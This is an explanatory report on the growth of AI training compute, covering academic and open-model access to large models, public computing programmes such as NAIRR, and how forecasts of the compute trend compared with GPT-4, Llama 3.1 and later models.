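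OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but from June 2020 it offered the model through an API, which let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation for a fee. This allowed groups without their own chips to experiment with a model of 175 billion parameters.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, tested their own model and GPT-3, but could not see GPT-3's training data or the values inside its network. OpenAI did not confirm which model size each of its four products used, so they relied on outside estimates, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested their own model both with and without five solved examples per question, but could afford to test GPT-3 only without them.

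An API can also make results hard to interpret. Meta's researchers compared OPT-175B with OpenAI's largest GPT-3 product at recognising racist and sexist statements. In one version of the test, OPT-175B scored 0.76 and GPT-3 scored 0.35, where 1 is perfect. *OPT* suggests two possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have added safety controls to the product, or OPT-175B may have learned from the unmoderated social media posts in its training data. Without access to GPT-3 itself, the team could not tell which. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison now, because the company shut down its original GPT-3 products in January 2024.

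### Collective training projects

Some researchers decided to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They assembled the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes of text, and in 2021 released GPT-Neo, with versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters trained on Google's TPUs. Larger models followed, from EleutherAI and others:

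| Model | Parameters | Chips | Training time | Source of the chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2021 | 6 billion | 128 TPU v3 | 5 weeks | Google, donated | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022 | 20 billion | 96 A100 | 11 weeks | CoreWeave, donated | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 175 billion | 992 A100 | 2 months | Meta's own | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | 384 A100 | 3.5 months | French government grant | 3.9 × 10^23 |

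The last column applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

InfoQ (2021) reported that GPT-J was about as accurate as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. EleutherAI says on the model's download page that the project would not have been possible without computing time from Google's TPU Research Cloud. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B.

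GPT-NeoX-20B used less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Without solved examples, it scored 72% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. This was close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's largest GPT-3 product. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26% and the OpenAI model scored 41%.

The team had enough chips for one full run but not for a proper search for the best settings. Black and colleagues therefore chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for two versions of GPT-3, and they thought their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also discovered a programming mistake too late to restart training, though small experiments suggested that it did no harm.

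Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI's volunteers sometimes lost interest or delivered work late, which slowed projects. Because EleutherAI discussed its research in public, better-funded groups could also take its ideas and publish first.

BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, was much larger. The company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started it, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered. Public agencies gave it 1.08 million GPU-hours on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. The participants chose to train the model on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, while most large models of the time were trained mainly on English.

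BigScience still depended on access to newer hardware. In early tests on V100 chips, training of a 104-billion-parameter model became unstable and did not recover. *BLOOM* attributes this to the 16-bit number format used on those chips, which cannot represent very large values. The A100s in the final run supported a different 16-bit format with a wider range, and the problem went away.

The project also could not easily change course. BLOOM was already training when Hoffmann and colleagues published their revised scaling laws. The team responded by adding 25 billion tokens, which brought the total to 366 billion, still only about two per parameter. At the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters.

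OPT-175B was a company project, but Meta built it for outside researchers to study. Meta released smaller versions of up to 66 billion parameters and gave the full model to academic, government, civil society and industry researchers who applied. It also published its code and training log. On 16 standard tests with no solved examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. Results on the other three were erratic for both the OPT and GPT-3 models.

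### Training on one machine

A group with a small budget could train a model from scratch if it accepted one much smaller than the largest models. In *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021), Izsak, Berchansky and Levy trained a BERT-like model in 24 hours on a single server with eight inexpensive GPUs. The model was competitive with the smaller version of BERT on a standard set of language tests. Training took 192 GPU-hours, compared with more than a million for BLOOM.

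Geiping and Goldstein went further in *Cramming* (2022), limiting themselves to one GPU for one day. Their best model came close to BERT on the same kind of tests. Most changes to the network's design made little difference because results depended mainly on how much computation went into training. Even at this scale, performance closely followed the scaling laws found in much larger experiments.

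Later software made academic hardware more useful. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had trained on 64 GPUs in three days could be reproduced on four GPUs in 18 days, using about a third of the original GPU time. In *Train a GPT2 model with JAX on TPU for free* (2025), Wei of Google shows how to train a GPT-2-style model on chips that the company offers free online.

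Academics with any access to GPUs typically have between one and eight, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Eight A100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days perform

8 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with about 4.6 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-2. It is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

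A group without a large budget can compare designs, training data and methods, and can repeat its experiments, but it cannot study abilities that appear only in larger models. For example, a group that tested only the smallest version of GPT-3 could have wrongly concluded that solved examples in the prompt only lower scores on LAMBADA.

### Public computing programmes

When OpenAI added older systems to its compute analysis in 2019, it wrote that policymakers should consider increasing funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming more expensive.

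The US Congress used the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to order a plan for a shared national facility. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which would give researchers and students computing time, data and training. Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) puts the price at $2.6 billion over six years.

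The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, started a much smaller pilot in January 2024. It relied largely on existing supercomputers and contributions from companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines had a combined peak speed of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equal to that of about 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

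AI projects received a small part of that capacity. CSET estimated their total allocation at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of what the machines could perform in a year at full speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, took about 12 times as much compute to train. The allocation was also split among many projects. Summit, an older supercomputer due to shut down that October, provided 87.5% of the pilot's capacity.

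British and European governments have built newer machines. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, the largest part of Britain's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s. JUPITER in Germany, a joint European project, has about 24,000. Both came into full use in 2025. The table below estimates how long each system would take to repeat two company training runs if one project used the whole machine and ran it at 40% of peak speed.

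| System | Chips | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin purchase, 2024 | 600 H100 | 15 days | 5 years |
| All machines in the NAIRR pilot, 2024 | Equal to 5,000 H100 | 2.4 days | 290 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 1.7 days | 200 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 GH200 | 9 hours | 46 days |
| xAI cluster, 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 2 hours | 11 days |

A well-equipped university could therefore reproduce GPT-3 four years after its release, but not a leading model from that time. The figures for the public machines are optimistic because many users share those machines. The NAIRR figure is especially optimistic because GPT-3's training reached only 20% of peak speed on the type of chip that Summit uses.

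*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware of the leading systems costs billions of dollars. The Task Force's entire six-year request might have paid for the hardware of one such system.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million a year the Task Force had requested for operations (FedScoop). The award pays for coordination, a website and user support, not large numbers of chips. A separate $100 million programme will initially support ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Senators also reintroduced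 a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk).

Most users need access to a few chips more than the ability to train a leading model. The NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team that trained a model to identify crop pests from 134 million captioned images, and another that showed how an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. A third project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers use shared machines to examine the computations inside large language models, which was not possible through GPT-3's API.

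Donated computing time can also make a noticeable difference at this scale. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), Voltage Park promises one million H100 hours. If used as efficiently as BigScience used its A100s, those hours would be enough to train BLOOM about three times.

### Research goals and outside scrutiny

Some researchers objected to the field's direction as well as to unequal access. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni argued that researchers should judge methods by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. They described the computation needed to produce a result as proportional to the product of three quantities: the computation needed to process one example, the number of training examples and the number of trial runs. Doubling all three multiplies the total computation by eight, but readers can't see this increase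 if a paper reports only accuracy.

The 2019 paper "Green AI" proposed that papers report how many operations their results took, so that a method needing less computation could count as an advance even if it did not set a record for accuracy. It did not ask researchers to stop training large models. Reporting operations would help small groups publish useful work, though it would not give them the means to test their methods on large models.

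In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues questioned whether language models should keep getting larger. They argued that developers were collecting more text than they could document or check, and that models would learn the prejudices in it. They expected the environmental harm to fall partly on communities that gained little from the technology. They also thought that using larger models to raise test scores diverted effort from understanding language. Later models proved much more capable than the paper's comparison to parrots suggests, but the reasons for documenting training data apply however capable a model is. BigScience's list of 498 source datasets shows that a large project could at least record where its text came from.

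Besiroglu and colleagues are more concerned about who will examine large models for faults. Companies have good reasons to test the products they sell and can observe how millions of people use them. But customers often cannot judge the risks, some harms affect people who are not customers, and being first to market can pay better than careful testing. University researchers are more independent and have more reason to publish what they find. Besiroglu and colleagues cite reports that one of the Google employees who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper lost her job because of it, though Google said she had resigned.

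This argument about incentives is plausible, but Besiroglu and colleagues did not directly measure scrutiny, such as whether outsiders found fewer faults. They showed that universities trained fewer large models and that company researchers published code less often. They propose giving researchers special access to company models, paying independent auditors and reserving some public computing time for safety research. All three could improve scrutiny without requiring universities to train large models.

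### How much company releases helped

Software and models released by companies also let many more people take part. GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM were both trained with code built on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Companies benefit from such releases because outsiders test and improve the technology for free, new employees already know how to use it, and the company can sell related products. These benefits make further releases likely, but a company can stop if it no longer gains from them.

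Released weights do not always come with the other material researchers need, such as the training text, which helps them check whether a language model repeats passages from it. EleutherAI published its training text, the Pile, as well as its models. Black and colleagues list several studies of memorisation and other faults that public models had made possible. Black and colleagues also saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B every 1,000 updates, so others could study how it changed during training. Critics feared that open models would help people cause harm. Black and colleagues replied that the companies and governments able to train their own models could do far more damage, though they limited their case for release to the circumstances of GPT-NeoX-20B.

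Recent models provide some of the best evidence that releasing models widens access. Researchers waited two years after GPT-3 for a freely downloadable model of its size. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

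Researchers outside the leading companies can therefore study models close to the best on the market, though not necessarily build them. Companies trained the leading downloadable models, so outsiders still depend on those companies' decisions about design, data and release. They also need enough hardware to run what they download. Storing Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter takes 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An academic with eight such GPUs would have to compress the model further or pay someone else to run it.

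## What forecasters inferred from the trend, and how it held up

OpenAI's 2018 estimate that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months soon became evidence in arguments about the future of AI. Forecasters broadly agreed that such fast growth could not last long, but disagreed about when it would end and what it meant for AI systems' abilities.

### OpenAI's case for preparing early

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI argued that the growth could continue "for several more years". More compute seemed to improve results predictably in many fields, so developers had a reason to keep buying it. New companies were designing AI chips, and developers could combine several recent methods for using more chips at once. Companies could also afford far more chips for training, because the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars and most of the computation for neural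 networks still went into running finished models.

OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. It thought the absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at tenfold growth a year, those limits were fairly close. Going from $5 million of hardware to $1 trillion, a 200,000-fold increase, would take little more than five years at constant prices.

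OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in training compute would stop soon, a more cautious claim than a forecast that it would continue. It also wrote that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough reason to start work on safety and misuse, so its argument for preparing did not depend on the growth continuing.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, telling a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware technologies. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero had used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Growing tenfold each year for five years, training compute would have reached about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 800 times less.

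### When the money would run out

Carey calculated how long anyone could afford the trend:

1. The compute used in the largest run grew tenfold in about a year.
2. The price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run still grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, including trial runs.
4. A company could spend at most about $20 billion on one project, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about what the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

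Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey estimated that it could last about ten years at most.

In the second step, Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this brings the limits forward by three to six months, which hardly affects the argument.

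Carey presented these dates as upper limits, and they were correct as such, but the calculation was based on what developers could afford and did not predict how much they would choose to spend. Growth slowed long before anyone came close to spending that much. On Carey's figures, a company could have been paying $20 billion for a single training run by about 2022, whereas Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the slowdown began in January 2018, a few months before either OpenAI or Carey published.

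Carey also compared the trend with the computation in a human brain. The median available estimate was that simulating a brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, so simulating one for 18 years would take about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That might be enough compute for an AI system to learn what an 18-year-old can do, if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's and it had similar data and built-in knowledge. Carey expected the trend to reach this level within 3.5 years, but it took about seven years to come close, with xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

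This milestone is a poor guide to what a model can do, because that depends on whether the condition about algorithms is met. The brain estimates also differed by a factor of more than 100 billion. AlphaGo Zero had already used more compute than the lowest of them implied, and it could only play Go. Carey also considered a harder milestone, based on the 2.5 million games AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman. At an hour per game, a person would need almost 300 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for that long would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which no known training run has reached.

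### Why the same data could mean slower progress

*Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (Garfinkel, 2018) drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's chart. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they realised, each increase in compute must have produced less improvement than they thought. And if that growth was about to become unaffordable, as Carey had calculated, progress would soon slow.

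Suppose, for example, that a measure of ability rose by 20 points over 62 months. If compute had doubled every two years, that would be 2.6 doublings, each worth almost 8 points. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, there would be 18 doublings, each worth only 1.1 points. If compute growth then slowed to one doubling every two years, at 1.1 points per doubling, the measure would rise by about half a point a year instead of nearly four.

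Garfinkel noted that people usually see rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research while discovering new drugs at a steady rate. Anyone who interpreted rising spending on AI research differently needed to explain why.

If AI systems needed a threshold amount of compute to match the brain, faster growth would bring them to it sooner, even if each earlier doubling had achieved little. Garfinkel thought this argument was hard to make because it requires a good estimate of the threshold, evidence that developers would reach it before growth stopped, and a reason to think that this much compute would be nearly sufficient. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, whose compute might matter less than the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

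Garfinkel's logic was sound, but several of the facts turned out differently. Growth slowed from tenfold to four- or fivefold a year, which is still far faster than Moore's law. The 300,000-fold increase he was interpreting also depended on AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. Apart from DeepMind's game-playing systems, the largest training run in OpenAI's analysis was for Google's translation system GNMT, which used about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. Measured from AlexNet to GNMT, compute had doubled fewer times, so each doubling had brought somewhat more progress than the chart implied.

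The value of a doubling also depended on the kind of system being scaled up. Scaling up a Go program made it better at Go, while scaling up language models gave them abilities in many tasks. Garfinkel had limited his forecast to a world without major changes to the status quo, and the move to large language models was such a change.

### The 2022 forecast of a break

Four years later, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET extended the 3.4-month doubling trend in a report also titled *AI and Compute* (2022) and estimated its cost at Google's cloud rates. At about $450 per petaflop/s-day on TPU v3 chips running at full speed, training GPT-3 would cost $1.65 million. They deliberately chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem.

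| Date | Cost of the largest run if the trend continued |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, equivalent to a year of the Apollo programme as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP |

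Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of training would pass US GDP only 11 months later than it would if prices stayed constant.

Lohn and Musser reached a similar date from the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million accelerators a year went into data centres, which was probably a large overestimate. By December 2025, training one model on the trend would have needed all of them for three years. Having ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by only a year. They also reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread transformers over many more chips. This concern has held up less well. Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 GPUs in 2021, and Meta later trained Llama 3 on 16,384.

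Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while their trend line predicted 20,000 for the largest model at that date. GPT-3 was therefore only about eight months behind the trend, a much milder slowdown than Lyzhov had found. The results differ because Lyzhov measured growth from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 50 times as much compute as Lohn and Musser's line implies for 2017.

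Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not continue, and they expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly. They were less accurate about what developers would do next. GPT-4 had not yet appeared, and they suggested that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code. They expected the field to shift from training ever larger general models towards fine-tuning and specialised applications, but 14 months later OpenAI released GPT-4.

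Their estimate of GPT-4's training compute, however, was close, at twice the current estimate. They defined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP) and cost about $200 million. Much of the match was luck, because Hoffmann and colleagues soon showed that those scaling laws led to models that were much too large for their compute.

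### Testing the growth rates on GPT-4

GPT-4 also allows a comparison of the rival growth rates. It came out 34 months after GPT-3 and used an estimated 67 times as much training compute. The figures below extend GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP over those 34 months at each rate. Epoch AI published this calculation for 4x and 5x a year, but the other rows are arithmetic, not forecasts anyone made at the time.

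| Growth rate | Basis | Predicted compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | OpenAI's trend for 2012 to 2017 | 3 × 10^26 | 15 times too high |
| 6.9x a year | Frontier models up to June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 3.6 times too high |
| 5x a year | Recent models up to 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.4 times too high |
| 4x a year | Recent models up to 2024 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 times too low |
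| 3.2x a year | Notable models up to June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 times too low |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | Very large models, 2015 to 2022 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 times too low |
| Doubling every two years | The trend before 2012 | 8 × 10^23 | 25 times too low |

The actual growth between the two models was about 4.4x a year, the same as Epoch AI's current long-run rate for notable models.

The middle rows succeed partly because of hindsight. Epoch AI calls its exercise a retrodiction, meaning a prediction of something that has already happened, and its 4x and 5x rates came from data that included GPT-4. It acknowledged that a forecaster using only models released before GPT-3 would have had to choose between growth rates of about 3x and 7x a year. The predictions from those two rates still bracket GPT-4, but the higher is nine times the lower. By December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra,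 the gap would have widened, with predictions of 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25.

GPT-4 is also a weak test because OpenAI never published its training compute, and every row in the table falls within the wide margin of error of Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Llama 3.1 405B, released 50 months after GPT-3, is a better test because Meta reported its compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A two-year doubling time would have predicted a thirtieth of that. The 3.4-month trend would have predicted 8 × 10^27, well above any training run known to date. Llama 3.1 405B was not the largest model of its time, so it cannot be used to choose between 4x and 5x.

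### Compute growth since GPT-4

Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest run it knows of, Grok 4's, used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3's, or growth of 4.3x a year over five years.

If the training compute record had grown 4x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI has not identified a run that large. This could be an early sign of another slowdown, but developers now disclose so little that a larger run may have gone unnoticed.

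Training compute growth might fall back to the pace of Moore's law once budgets stop rising quickly, but it has not done so yet. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* points out that growth could eventually be slower than it was before deep learning. If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year, and the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, training compute would double about every 27 months.

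### More capable models without larger runs

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Training compute growing 4x a year from GPT-3 would have passed that level in mid-2024. Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

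This does not contradict Epoch AI's trend, which tracks the largest training runs across all developers. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more. He still lowered his own estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for an earlier group of Claude models. According to the original post, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

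Anthropic may also be unusual. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute before. According to an update quoted on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It added that future models would be much bigger.

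Garfinkel had reasoned that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each operation must have achieved less. By the same reasoning, if Claude models used less compute than people thought, as these overestimates suggest, better methods must have made each operation achieve more. In 2024, Epoch AI had estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from greater scale. Kaplan's claim covers a later period and one company's models, so both could be right.

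Kaplan also published figures that separate a model's abilities from its pretraining loss, which is its error at predicting text after the first stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report several of these figures. The ability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
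|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored lower. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 predict loss, so they could not have predicted these differences in scores.

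Even falling loss has not improved capability scores at a steady rate. The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the years before. Capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why.

The weak link between compute and ability now matters in law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. McCandlish warned that relying on this threshold alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

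Compute trends were most useful for predicting the size of the next training runs. A forecaster in 2020 who chose a rate between 3x and 7x a year would have predicted GPT-4's training compute to within about a factor of four. The trends were of little use for predicting changes in the growth rate, since the slowdown of around 2018 had probably begun before OpenAI published its chart. They were least useful for predicting abilities. None of the 2018 forecasters predicted that most of the extra compute would go into training models to predict text, or that these models would be able to write code and answer exam questions.
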